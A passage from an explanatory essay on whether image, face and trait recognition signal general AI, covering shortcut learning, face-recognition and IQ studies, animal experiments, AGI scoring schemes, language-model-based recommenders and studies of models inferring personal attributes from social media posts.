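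This suggests that faces carry a little political information beyond grooming and pose, and that people can read it about as well as the software. The software no longer had the large advantage it appeared to have in 2021. Some of that advantage may have come from cues in self-chosen photographs, and some from comparing different studies. A sample of 591 also gives software few examples to learn from, so it might outperform people again in a larger laboratory study.

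Claims about personality have a similar weakness. Kosinski cites accuracies of 64% for software and 57% for people, again from separate studies. Marius Guenzel and colleagues, in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), used software to estimate five personality traits from the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 business-school graduates, and found that the estimates helped to predict pay and career progress. This is useful to economists, but it doesn't show that the software detected personality. Employers also see faces, and if they favour people who look conscientious, software that measures how conscientious people look will predict salaries, even if looks don't reflect actual conscientiousness.

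### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Make-up, brightness and camera angle may be shortcuts, like the cues that help language programs pass reading tests. Robert Geirhos and colleagues point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that shortcuts work on the standard test but fail when conditions change.

Networks learn shortcuts because training rewards anything that reduces errors. Suppose 95 of every 100 photographs of cows show grass, but only 5 of every 100 photographs of camels do. A program that labels a photograph "cow" if it detects grass and "camel" otherwise will be right 95% of the time without having learned anything about cows. Testing it on new photographs from the same collection won't expose the problem, because most of those cows are standing on grass too. The problem will show up only in tests on photographs with different backgrounds, such as a cow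 on a beach.

Medical software has made this mistake with real X-rays. John Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that a network trained to detect pneumonia could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the hospitals than at another, so the hospital was a good predictor of the diagnosis. The network often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data.

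In an earlier paper, from 2019, Geirhos and colleagues looked for a shortcut in object recognition by making pictures in which an object's shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96% of the time. A standard network trained on ImageNet went by shape only 22% of the time and by texture otherwise. Nobody would have noticed this difference on ordinary photographs, because an object's shape and texture normally agree.

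Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is for. If the aim is only to guess who is a lesbian, eyeshadow is good evidence. It becomes a shortcut when someone treats the guess as proof that the software has found something in the face itself, or that it understands people.

### Objects in unusual places

Researchers look for shortcuts by testing systems on pictures that lack the usual cues. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Andrei Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph objects in their own homes and told them where to put each object, which way to turn it and where to hold the camera. The 50,000 pictures include chairs lying on their backs and hammers on beds. Networks that did well on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet, counting only the categories that the two collections share.

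Some of that loss came from clutter rather than odd angles. Ali Borji later showed that the networks did considerably better when given only the part of the picture containing the object. But people can find a hammer in a messy bedroom, so the errors still count as a failure of the networks.

Newer systems have closed much of the gap. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared an ordinary network with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and their captions. On ImageNet, 76.2% of each model's first guesses were correct, but on ObjectNet the ordinary network scored 32.6% and CLIP 72.3%.

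In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported 87.6% accuracy on ObjectNet in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*. Their network also classified 87% of the pictures with conflicting shape and texture by shape, much closer to the human figure of 96% than older networks came. The claim that machines see only textures is therefore based on old networks. The change came from much larger networks and far more varied training data, which shows that shortcuts are not a permanent limit on the method.

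Some differences between people and AI remained in 2024. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, by Netta Ollikka and colleagues, found that people were very good at this task, while all the vision networks and general-purpose models tested except Google's Gemini did much worse on unusual poses than on normal ones. When people had only a brief glimpse, they did no better than the networks, so they had apparently been using the extra time to work something out. This fits Sutskever's argument that a network with a few layers can do what a person does in a tenth of a second, but that argument doesn't cover recognition that takes people longer.

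### Whether people are any different

Defenders of these systems can reply that people use shortcuts too, as students do when they memorise answers for an exam. The workers who matched pictures of celebrities with the faces blacked out were plainly not recognising faces. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a study in which people identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from Facebook photographs the men had posted themselves, but with only 52% accuracy from photographs posted by friends. This suggests that the people judging the photographs also relied on how the men chose to present themselves.

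People can also guess less accurately than a simple rule. Leuner summarises an experiment by Christopher Olivola and Alexander Todorov in which people guessed the sexual orientation of strangers from photographs. Survey respondents had estimated that 90% of the population was straight, but the participants called only 60% of the faces straight. They would have done better by answering "straight" every time.

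Using shortcuts doesn't by itself show that a system lacks intelligence. People probably also rely on simple cues, such as the grass around a cow, for much of what they recognize at a glance. But they can use other methods when the usual cue is missing or misleading. Someone who mistakes a cow on a beach for a large dog can look again and notice the udder. Someone told that a set of photographs comes from two hospitals can decide to ignore which hospital each one came from. A face classifier has no second method, and its developers usually discover the problem when its score drops.

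The reply also creates a problem for the argument it is meant to defend, which rests on the premise that people use their intelligence to read one another's traits. If people judge a stranger's politics or sexual orientation mostly from hair, glasses and head tilt, and do barely better than chance without those cues, then the human performance that machines have matched takes little intelligence, and matching it is weak evidence of general AI. Recognising objects from any angle and in any setting is much harder, and the systems that have come closest to doing so are mostly those with the broadest training.

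## Whether recognition and general intelligence go together

If recognition were a mark of general intelligence, those who recognise things better would also be more capable in other ways. Researchers can look for this link among people, animals and machines, because the members of each group vary in both.

Good recognition and general intelligence could each occur without the other. A system might recognise faces or objects very well and do little else. The more often that happens, the weaker good recognition is as evidence of general intelligence. A system might also have broad abilities but recognise things badly. If so, a machine's mistakes with pictures would be a poor reason to think general AI is far away. Good recognition could still be a sign of general intelligence, just as a distinctive rash can be a good sign of measles even if some people catch measles without one.

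### Face recognition and IQ

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so someone with a large vocabulary is usually better than average at number puzzles. Psychologists call whatever these tests have in common *general intelligence*, or *g*, and IQ tests estimate it. *From cognitive abilities to educational outcomes* (Shakeshaft, 2016) reports an average correlation of about 0.4 between specific mental abilities and *g*.

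The correlation is lower for remembering faces. Most researchers measure this with the Cambridge Face Memory Test, in which people memorise six men's faces, shown without hair or clothing, and then pick them out from sets of three. Wilmer, Germine and Nakayama (2014), in *Face recognition*, found an average correlation of 0.01 between this test and IQ across earlier studies. People who do well on the test also tend to be good at naming celebrities from photographs (a correlation of 0.52), so it does measure a real ability. But it shares only 3% of its variation with a test of memory for word pairs, and 7% with a test of memory for abstract art.

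Studies of twins suggest that the genes involved are also mostly different. Shakeshaft and Robert Plomin tested British twins on faces, on cars and on two measures of *g*, a vocabulary test and a set of visual puzzles. Jarrett (2015), in *New genetic evidence suggests face recognition is a very special human skill*, gives the sample as 2,149 people, including 375 pairs of identical twins and 549 non-identical pairs. Identical twins share all their genes, while non-identical twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, doubling the difference between their correlations gives a rough estimate of heritability, the share of the variation that comes from genes. For face recognition the correlations were 0.60 for identical twins and 0.30 for non-identical twins of the same sex:

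heritability = 2 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 60%

In a fuller model, genetic differences accounted for 61% of the variation in the twins' face recognition scores, and only about a tenth of that genetic influence also affected *g*. The face scores correlated at 0.16 with *g* and at 0.29 with the twins' car recognition scores. Shakeshaft also found that face recognition helped predict grades in English but not in science or mathematics, whereas *g* predicts school achievement in general.

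The twin study unexpectedly found that recognising cars was nearly as independent of *g* as recognising faces. Shakeshaft acknowledges that neither of the tests used to measure *g* involved memory, so they may have missed part of what general intelligence contributes to both tasks.

The low correlations may also partly reflect how psychologists decide what counts as intelligence. Wilmer and colleagues describe two cases in which test designers included a face test in a larger set and later abandoned it. A social intelligence test from the late 1920s fell out of favour because its parts, especially the one on faces, were only weakly related to one another. Designers added a section on faces to a widely used memory test in 1997, then removed it from the next edition after critics complained that it didn't correlate with the other sections. If designers keep only tests that correlate with one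 another, they will leave out abilities that are unrelated to the rest.

### Evidence for a stronger link

Walker, Palermo and Gignac (2025), in *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication*, found a closer connection. They gave 253 adults four tests of other mental abilities and four face tests: spotting a face in a degraded picture, telling faces apart, remembering them and reading their expressions. General face ability, estimated from all four face tests, correlated 0.48 with general intelligence (*g*), while face memory alone correlated 0.31.

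The results differ partly because the studies measured different skills. Walker and colleagues cite average correlations with intelligence of 0.42 for comparing faces that stay in view, 0.26 for remembering faces and 0.19 for reading expressions. Measurement error also matters, since two imperfect tests will correlate less than the abilities they measure. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the two tests' reliabilities multiplied together, where a perfectly consistent test has a reliability of 1. If both reliabilities in the twin study were 0.8, its correlation of 0.16 would become:

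0.16 ÷ √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.20

That is still below 0.31, perhaps partly because many studies tested only university students, whose intelligence varies less than the public's.

Even the higher figures leave room for people who are extremely good or bad with faces and otherwise ordinary. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. Someone better at remembering faces than 99% of people is 2.33 standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.26 and scores follow a bell curve, the expected IQ of such a *super-recogniser* is only slightly above average:

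100 + 0.26 × 2.33 × 15 = 109

At the other extreme, people with *developmental prosopagnosia*, or face blindness, have severe difficulty recognising faces despite having no known brain injury. About 2% to 3% of adults have it, though that figure depends partly on the definition. Researchers usually diagnose it in people who score at least two standard deviations below average on a face memory test, and on a bell curve about 2.3% of people score that low. By the same calculation as before, someone at that cutoff has an expected IQ of 92, well within the normal range.

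Face blindness can also leave recognition of other things intact. *Evidence for normal novel object recognition abilities in developmental prosopagnosia* reports on 30 people with the condition who took a test like the Cambridge one, but with unfamiliar objects instead of faces. Twenty-two of them had severely impaired face recognition but preserved object recognition, and only one of the 30 scored more than two standard deviations below average on the objects.

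The best evidence that recognition is linked to intelligence comes from studies of object recognition. Psychologists have found that people who are good at telling apart similar objects of one kind tend to be good with other kinds too, and they call this general ability *o*. *Object recognition ability predicts episodic location memory, enhanced by meaningfulness* (Gronau, Smithson and Gauthier, 2026) measured *o* in 154 adults with eight tasks that used mostly invented objects, so that knowledge of birds or cars couldn't help. *o* correlated with general intelligence (*g*) at 0.63, much higher than the correlation for face recognition.

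| Ability | Correlation with intelligence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering faces, average of earlier studies | 0.01 | Wilmer and colleagues |
| Remembering faces, British twins | 0.16 | Shakeshaft |
| Remembering faces, average of 23 samples | 0.26 | cited by Walker and colleagues |
| Comparing faces in view, average of 11 studies | 0.42 | cited by Walker and colleagues |
| General ability with faces | 0.48 | Walker and colleagues |
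| Recognising objects (*o*) | 0.63 | Gronau and colleagues |

A correlation of 0.63 means that the two abilities share about 40% of their variation. Gronau and colleagues still consider *o* clearly distinct from *g*. They found that *o* predicted how well people remembered where objects had appeared, even after they accounted for intelligence and working memory. Other researchers have found less overlap. *Individual differences in perceptual abilities in medical imaging* cites earlier evidence that the ability to recognise unfamiliar objects is independent of general intelligence. That work used a single memory test, while Gronau and colleagues combined eight tasks, which should give a more reliable measure. They also tested people online, which may have raised the correlation because people who concentrate harder may do better on every task, although they excluded those who failed simple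 attention checks.

A person's skill at recognising objects gives some information about their intelligence, and their memory for faces gives less. But differences between people can't settle whether recognition requires general intelligence. Nearly all adults are strong enough to turn a key, so strength hardly predicts which adults can open a front door, even though a newborn is too weak to do it. Perhaps recognising faces similarly needs a level of general intelligence that nearly everyone has. To find out, we need to look at creatures with much less general intelligence.

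### Bees, fish and pigeons

Researchers have trained honeybees to tell human faces apart, although bees don't recognise one another by their faces and identify members of other colonies mostly by smell. *Insect Brains Use Image Interpolation Mechanisms to Recognise Rotated Objects* describes one experiment, in which black-and-white photographs hung on a rotating screen. A bee got sugar solution for landing at the right face and bitter quinine for the wrong one. The researchers kept moving the pictures so that the bee couldn't just learn a position. Testing each bee took six to seven hours.

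In *Does Holistic Processing Require a Large Brain?*, 12 honeybees learned to distinguish two human faces and then chose correctly 86% of the time without a reward, compared with 50% for guessing. When they saw only the inner parts of the faces, they were right 60% of the time. When the researchers put the same outer part around both sets of inner features, accuracy returned to 86%. The bees couldn't have used the outer part to distinguish the faces, since it was the same on both, so they seem to have used the inner features better as part of a whole face.

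Learning to pick out a photograph is easier than learning to recognise a person. *The Evolution of Holistic Processing of Faces* argues that an early, much-cited experiment by Dyer and colleagues didn't show that bees could recognise individuals, and adds that bees might do the task very differently from people. A bee that always lands at the right picture may have learned only a pattern of light and dark.

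*Discrimination of human faces by archerfish (Toxotes chatareus)* reports that archerfish, which shoot down insects with jets of water, learned to pick out one human face from 44 others, with a peak accuracy of between 77% and 89%. They could still do it after the researchers removed differences in brightness, colour and head shape. Fish have no neocortex, the part of the brain that people use for much of recognition. But according to *Recognition of natural objects in the archerfish*, their accuracy fell markedly when they saw the same face from a different angle. The fish did much better with rotated pictures of insects and leaves, which matter more to them in the wild.

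In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) rewarded pigeons with food for correctly sorting microscope images of breast tissue into benign and malignant, a task that takes human experts years to master. The pigeons became very good at it, though they presumably don't know what cancer is.

These experiments show that some kinds of recognition that look intelligent in people don't require anything like human intelligence. They don't show this for human-level recognition, because no bee or fish has had to identify thousands of people of different ages and in different lighting. Someone who thinks recognition and general intelligence go together could add that the animals do have a kind of general ability, since bees learned human faces within a day even though evolution hadn't prepared them for it. By Chollet's standard of efficient learning,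 that speed is more impressive than the final score. But the speed would be evidence of efficient learning, and someone who saw only the trained bee choosing the right face couldn't tell how quickly it had learned.

### Specialised and general-purpose machines

Machines are a better test of whether human-level recognition requires general intelligence, because specialised systems such as DeepFace and its successors do as well as people on face recognition tests and can do nothing else. General-purpose models are large models trained on broad data, often text and images together, that perform many tasks on instruction. If recognition and generality went together in machines, these models should recognise faces even better than the specialised systems.

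So far, general-purpose models have been worse than specialised systems at recognising faces. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, gave general-purpose models with publicly available weights the same tests researchers use for specialised systems, including the celebrity pairs on which Facebook tested DeepFace. The models picked up meaningful information about faces but were less accurate than specialised systems when a test called for high precision. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) also found a clear gap. On a large test, the specialised networks accepted more than 98% of true matches at a cutoff that wrongly accepted only one in 10,000 pairs of different people. The broader models did worse at every cutoff and relied more on what was visible around the face.

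*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured the face-matching errors of nine models that accept both images and text. It reports the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the cutoff where a model is as likely to reject two pictures of the same person as to accept pictures of two different people. Guessing gives 50%. Four general-purpose models had rates between 16% and 34% when they could compare several pictures of each person. On a test with less material for each person, two models that had done relatively well before had rates of about 35%. Another model was unusable because it gave only two different similarity scores across all the faces. FaceLLM-8B, which its developers had adapted for faces, was the best at separating matching from non-matching faces.

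Most of these general-purpose models are small, and the leading commercial ones might do considerably better. The general-purpose models also weren't trained for this task, while a specialised network may have learned from millions of labelled faces. A high score on a face test is therefore a poor guide to generality, and the systems that scored best in these studies could do the fewest other things.

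### How much vision counts in one definition of general AI

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, provides a way to quantify how much recognition contributes to general AI. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental tests correlate in people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system with 100 points counts as general AI. Vision is one of the ten, and the paper divides it further.

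| | Maximum | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving images and video | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Generating images and video | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Visual reasoning | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Searching a complicated scene | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All vision | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| The other nine abilities | 90 | 27 | 53 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 57 |

A program that could only label pictures of everyday things would get two points out of 100, if it were accurate enough on both ordinary and unusual pictures. A system that only matched faces would get none, because the recognition task covers objects, places and facial expressions. Ranking videos by predicted watch time isn't one of the scored tasks.

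The item closest to understanding people is theory of mind, which is worth two points under reasoning. In one sample question, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. To answer correctly, it has to keep track of what Mary has seen. A feed can predict that someone will like a video without this kind of reasoning. GPT-5 received both points for theory of mind and none for visual reasoning in the same assessment.

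The visual reasoning tasks include reading a clock, mentally rotating a shape and working out how a flat pattern folds into a cube. The search tasks include solving a maze and counting the fingers on a hand. A system gets the points for a group only if it is proficient at all the tasks in it, so GPT-5 may have passed some of these tasks despite its zeros. The website for *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the results are current only to 2025, and newer models may do better.

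GPT-4's score also shows that a system can have fairly broad abilities without recognising anything in an image. Hendrycks and colleagues treated GPT-4 as unable to see, yet it earned points for knowledge, writing, mathematics and memory. People blind from birth are a much stronger example. Under their definition, blind people would lose all 10 points for vision and four for visual working memory, so they could score at most 86, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence.

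The weights can be disputed for other reasons too. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system with 90% of the marks for speed would earn nine points even if it had no long-term memory, and doubts that such a system could be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) says tests such as ImageNet measure specialisation rather than generality, and criticises combining the ten abilities with a simple average. With an average, strength in one area can hide a complete failure in another. If we multiplied the ten scores instead, GPT-5's zero for long-term memory would reduce its total to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

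A defender of recognition could therefore argue for giving vision more weight, perhaps because a general AI would need to use computer screens or work in a kitchen. But even if vision were worth 30 points, divided in the same proportions, labelling pictures would earn only six.

### A common factor across AI tests

If AI systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do, a good score on any test might be a sign of general ability. *A Definition of AGI* cites 2024 work by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found that the abilities of large language models are closely related to one another. It also reports that these abilities correlate highly with the amount of computing power used in training.

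Researchers look for such a pattern by making a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates, then look for a single number per model, the *common factor*, that accounts for as much of the shared variation as possible. The method resembles the one that summarised thousands of Facebook Likes with 100 components. If one factor accounts for most of the variation, knowing a model's score on one test helps predict its scores on the rest.

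A factor like this can appear even if none of the abilities depends on the others. Among schoolchildren of different ages, those with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabularies grow with age. Computing power may play the same role in language models. Training a larger model on more data usually improves translation, arithmetic and image captioning together, whether or not captioning helps with arithmetic. Researchers could check this by comparing models trained with the same computing power to see whether those that are better at recognition are also better at everything else.

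The result also depends on which systems are in the table. Suppose three general-purpose models and one specialised face recogniser take a reading test and a face-matching test, with these invented scores:

| System | Reading | Face matching |
|---|---|---|
| Small general-purpose model | 40 | 60 |
| Medium general-purpose model | 60 | 70 |
| Large general-purpose model | 80 | 80 |
| Face recogniser | 0 | 99 |

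Among the three general-purpose models, the correlation between reading and face matching is 1. Adding the face recogniser changes it to −0.53, so better face matching now tends to go with worse reading. Each figure holds only for the group of systems it came from, so we can't infer from a study of language models what a high score means for a different kind of system.

Ilić and Gignac ask in their title whether the pattern they found indicates general intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. A common factor can't settle that, because test scores alone don't show how much training a model needed or how it would cope with something unfamiliar. The common factor does support a limited version of the argument from recognition. If a new general-purpose model is much better than its predecessor at recognising objects, it has probably improved in other ways too, because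 the same extra training tends to improve everything. That reasoning doesn't extend to single-task systems such as TikTok's feed or a passport scanner.

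## Whether the methods carried over to general systems

Single-task systems can contribute methods to general AI. For example, today's general-purpose models use many of the techniques behind the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. Recommender developers have mostly borrowed methods from general AI instead, and some companies now build recommenders out of language models.

### From labelled pictures to general-purpose models

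Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built the winning network at the University of Toronto. It had about 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The network got 15.3% of the contest's pictures wrong, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

During training, a program showed the network a batch of photographs and measured how far its guesses were from the correct labels. For each of the network's 60 million numbers, the program calculated whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the error. It then adjusted all the numbers slightly in those directions and moved on to the next batch. This procedure works on anything that people can write as numbers, as long as they can measure the error. Graphics chips suit it because most of the work is multiplying and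 adding large tables of numbers, and the chips do many of these calculations at once.

The Toronto team found that bigger networks did better, and they expected further gains just from faster chips and larger datasets. The language model GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, nearly 3,000 times as many as their 2012 network.

At least one piece of engineering also passed directly from vision to language. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft were trying to train image recognisers with more than 100 layers, and found that very deep networks learned better if each block of layers only had to correct its input:

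output = input + correction

These *residual connections* are now a standard part of language models.

General systems also needed methods from elsewhere. The 2012 network took a picture of fixed size and chose among 1,000 labels, whereas a passage of text can be any length and its words can depend on others far away. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the *transformer*, a network that calculates how relevant the words in a passage are to one another. It does this with dot products, much as X's feed matches users with posts, and then updates its representation of each word with information from the most relevant words. In "Ana put the cake in the oven because it was ready to bake", it would use mainly "cake" to interpret "it".

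The training task also changed. People had to label the contest's photographs, but a language model learns by predicting the next word of existing text, so the text supplies the right answers. Because that text includes recipes, proofs, quarrels and computer programs, a model that gets better at predicting it also learns some of what it needs for many other tasks.

Developers then train the model on good replies to instructions. They also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries answers and the training makes successful ones more likely. At first, success mostly meant a high rating from people. Developers later added mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

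Without the image contest, general-purpose models might have arrived later, but researchers already had other reasons to try deep networks on language. In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural network that predicted the next word in a text. By 2012, Microsoft, Google and IBM had used deep networks to improve speech recognition.

### The method as evidence

This history fits a view between the enthusiasts' and the sceptics', that the method behind image recognition was evidence of progress toward general AI but recognising images as well as people do was not. Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who reviewed what outsiders know about TikTok, and Sayash Kapoor offer a way to make this precise in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. They describe the history of computing as a "ladder of generality", where each higher rung reduces the effort people need to get a computer to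 do a new task. The table below lists their rungs, with two early kinds of programmable computer combined, and its second column applies the idea to sorting photographs of birds.

| Rung | What someone has to do for a new task |
|---|---|
| Special-purpose machines | Build another machine |
| Programmable computers | Write a program with rules for each bird |
| Machine learning | Collect labelled photographs and design the features to measure |
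| Deep learning | Collect labelled photographs and train a network on them |
| Pretrained models | Adapt an existing model with far fewer photographs |
| Instruction-tuned models | Describe the task in words |

The 2012 network helped establish the deep-learning rung of Narayanan and Kapoor's ladder because it learned features that engineers had previously designed by hand. DeepFace's near-human score two years later didn't reduce the work needed for any other task, though it sounded more impressive. By the same standard, the studies that predicted traits from Likes were on the machine-learning rung, however well their predictions compared with those of friends. Narayanan and Kapoor don't know how many rungs are left, so they can identify a method as a step up without knowing how close it is to the top.

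This view can't easily separate the method from the feat, because researchers learned that the method worked by seeing it win. Many computer vision experts had ignored deep networks until then. The result was therefore evidence too, because the method greatly reduced errors while using little knowledge specific to vision. We would have learned much less if a team had reached the same 15.3% error rate with thousands of hand-written rules about objects such as dogs and teapots.

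The view may also rely too much on hindsight. Support vector machines, which also learn from examples, spread to handwriting, text and biology in the 1990s and 2000s, but few people now think they were about to lead to general AI, so success in several fields was not enough to show progress toward it. Unlike deep networks, support vector machines became very slow to train on large datasets.

In 2017 a team at the Chinese company Baidu tested whether deep networks would keep improving with more training data. Errors in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech fell in a regular way as the data grew. This was better evidence of a general method than another record at matching faces would have been.

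### Recommendation as predicting what comes next

Several companies now train recommenders in much the same way as language models, which makes it possible to test the argument from method on social media itself. These *generative recommenders* continue a user's history as a language model continues a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.

At Meta, Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, describe a recommender that reads a user's history as a single series of items and actions. Their network, called HSTU, is a relative of the transformer and uses the residual connections invented for image recognition. For the TikTok user who hides an interest, a short history might run:

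dance clip, skipped; coming-out story, watched to the end; queer comedian, ?

The model ranks the comedian's clip by predicting the missing action, and searches for new clips by predicting the next item. Older systems at Meta relied on thousands of hand-designed features, such as how often a user had clicked on posts about a topic. Zhai and colleagues removed most of these, reasoning that a large enough model can work them out from the history.

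A language model chooses its next token from a fixed list of around 100,000, but a platform may have billions of items and get new ones every minute. YouTube's solution, which He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, describe, is to give each video a short series of codes that work like words. Software first turns the video's images, sound and text into an embedding. The first code names the nearest of 2,048 standard embeddings, the second describes what that choice left out by picking from 1,024 more, and each later code has half as many options as the one before. Three codes would already be enough for about a billion combinations:

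2,048 × 1,024 × 512 = 1,073,741,824

Videos with similar content therefore tend to share their first codes, and so do videos that people often watch together.

YouTube's engineers then take a language model already trained on ordinary text and train it further, half on viewing histories and half on descriptions of videos. The model learns which codes tend to follow others and how the codes relate to words. A last round of training teaches it to produce the codes of videos that users went on to click. More than 95% of the codes it produces match a real video. The system helps to choose videos on YouTube, and He and colleagues found that it did much better than a production model based on large tables of embeddings. They also note that ordinary language models, without the extra training, are worse at recommendation than specialised systems.

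X took less from its language model. The feed uses Grok-1's transformer code, and X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature. But the small ranker it released has two layers, compared with 64 in Grok-1, so at least that version can't contain everything Grok-1 learned from text. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, says in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that it is unclear what role Grok plays in choosing posts for the live feed.

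### What larger recommenders get better at

Zhai and colleagues found that their recommender kept improving as they used more computing power, while the older kind levelled off. They measured the *hit rate*, the share of cases in which the item a user engaged with next was among the 100 the model had picked. With C for the computing power used in training, their results fit this formula:

hit rate = 0.15 + 0.0195 × ln C

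Each tenfold increase in computing power (C) adds 0.0195 × 2.3, or about 4.5 percentage points, to the hit rate. Over the range tested, a hundredfold increase raised the hit rate from about 28% to about 37%. In live tests, the new ranker also improved Meta's main measure of engagement by 12.4%.

At Netflix, Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, found limits to this growth. They compared models with between 2 million and 1 billion adjustable numbers, not counting the embeddings and the final scoring step. Their score gives 1 point if the title the user chose was at the top of the model's list, 1/2 if it was second, 1/3 if it was third and so on, and then takes the average. For a model of size N, they fitted this curve:

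score = ceiling − (N ÷ N₀)^(−a)

The constants N₀ and a determine how quickly the second term shrinks as the model grows, and the ceiling is the score that the model would approach if it kept growing without limit.

| What the model predicts | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| Long-term personal taste | 0.311 |
| What a user will watch in the short term | 0.604 |
| Viewing driven by timing, new releases or general demand | 1.075 |

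A score can't exceed 1, so the last figure includes some estimation error. The ceiling for long-term taste is slightly below the score a model would get by always ranking the right title third. Netflix's model is therefore best at predicting viewing that depends least on the individual, and worst at predicting the lasting preferences people mean when they say a feed knows them. Xu and colleagues say the ceilings apply only to their current data and training methods. For long-term taste, the models they tested were still some way below the ceiling, and the largest scored 22.5% higher than the smallest.

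Netflix and Meta have trained recommenders on a scale similar to that of language models, but the recommenders only got better at recommending, whereas GPT-3 gained a wide range of abilities from its training. Netflix's recommender learns from 2 trillion records of behaviour in each round of training, which Xu and colleagues compare to the amount of text used for major language models. Meta's largest recommender used about as much computing power in a year as GPT-3 had needed.

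This difference comes largely from the data. A model that predicts the next line of a proof benefits from learning some mathematics, but viewing histories contain no proofs. The order of items in a viewing history also carries less information than the order of words in text. Xu and colleagues point out that someone may watch two films in either order, whereas swapping two words can change what a sentence means. Meta had deep networks, graphics chips and enormous scale, and together they produced a better feed rather than a general system. The argument from method therefore has to include broad data as part of the method.

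Meta's own tests show that its recommender relies mainly on patterns in what people do, and little on what posts are about. A version that used only the content of items had a hit rate of 11.6%, compared with 36.9% for the full system and 29.0% for the older one.

### Whether recommenders can do anything else

Recommenders built from language models can do more than rank, although most of their other abilities come from the language model.

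| System | What engineers started with | What it can do besides recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's HSTU | A new network, trained on user actions | Nothing reported |
| X's released ranker | Grok-1's code, adapted | Nothing; it gives probabilities of user actions |
| YouTube's PLUM | A pretrained language model | Write text, before its last round of training |
| Kuaishou's OneRec-Foundation | Qwen, a pretrained language model | Follow requests, explain its choices, answer general questions |

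The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025), by a team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes most generative recommenders as "proficient in pattern matching but lacking world knowledge". The team tried to add this knowledge in OneRec-Foundation, which can respond to a request such as "something relaxing" and explain in writing why a video suits a user. It also beat other recommenders by an average of 26.8% on ten Amazon shopping datasets, after learning mostly from Kuaishou's videos, advertisements and products. Its learning therefore carried over from one platform to another, but the task was still recommendation.

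The model's explanations are weak evidence that it can discover hidden traits, because it writes them from a profile that may already include the user's age, gender, searches and purchases, and another AI model grades them.

Training a language model to recommend can make it less general. The Kuaishou team had to add a separate stage of training to recover reasoning ability that the model had lost. In the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), two models trained only in recommendation scored zero on three tests of reasoning about users' interests. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model working from text descriptions, scored 59%, 41% and 18%. The zero scores may mean that the trained models could no longer answer in the required form, rather than that they had no relevant knowledge. With more varied training, the report's own recommender kept its original language model's abilities on four general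 tests, including mathematics.

These systems are good evidence that the methods of general AI are useful for recommendation. None of these reports describes a recommender whose training on user behaviour made it better at something unrelated, which would be evidence that recommendation methods carry over to general systems.

### Reading traits from what people write and post

General-purpose models can infer hidden attributes without being trained on users whose traits are known. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of 520 real Reddit users and asked for facts such as age, income and place of residence. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, the writer complains about getting stuck on the way to work waiting for a "hook turn", a right turn made from the left side of the road. GPT-4 named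 Melbourne, the city drivers mainly associate with the turn.

GPT-4 could infer traits from one person's comments and a question, while the Likes studies first needed data on tens of thousands of people with known traits. But human readers had supplied the correct answers by studying the same profiles with the help of search engines, so the 85% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers, not whether it was better than they were.

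Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, compared how well AI models and people could infer the traits of social media users. They created more than 500 fictional users, each with 12 traits, and had AI models write posts and generate pictures to match. Twenty computer science students then guessed the traits of some of these users, and could look things up online or ask a language model for help. The students scored 36% on average. All four models in the comparison scored higher, with Google's Gemini highest at 54%.

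The advantage was probably smaller than that. A plain average of the trait scores in the paper's table gives 37% for the students, 49% for Gemini and between 39% and 42% for the other three models. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Every model still beats the students on these figures, but the weakest by only two points.

| Trait | Students | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 55% | 92% |
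| Age | 22% | 61% |
| Hobbies | 17% | 57% |
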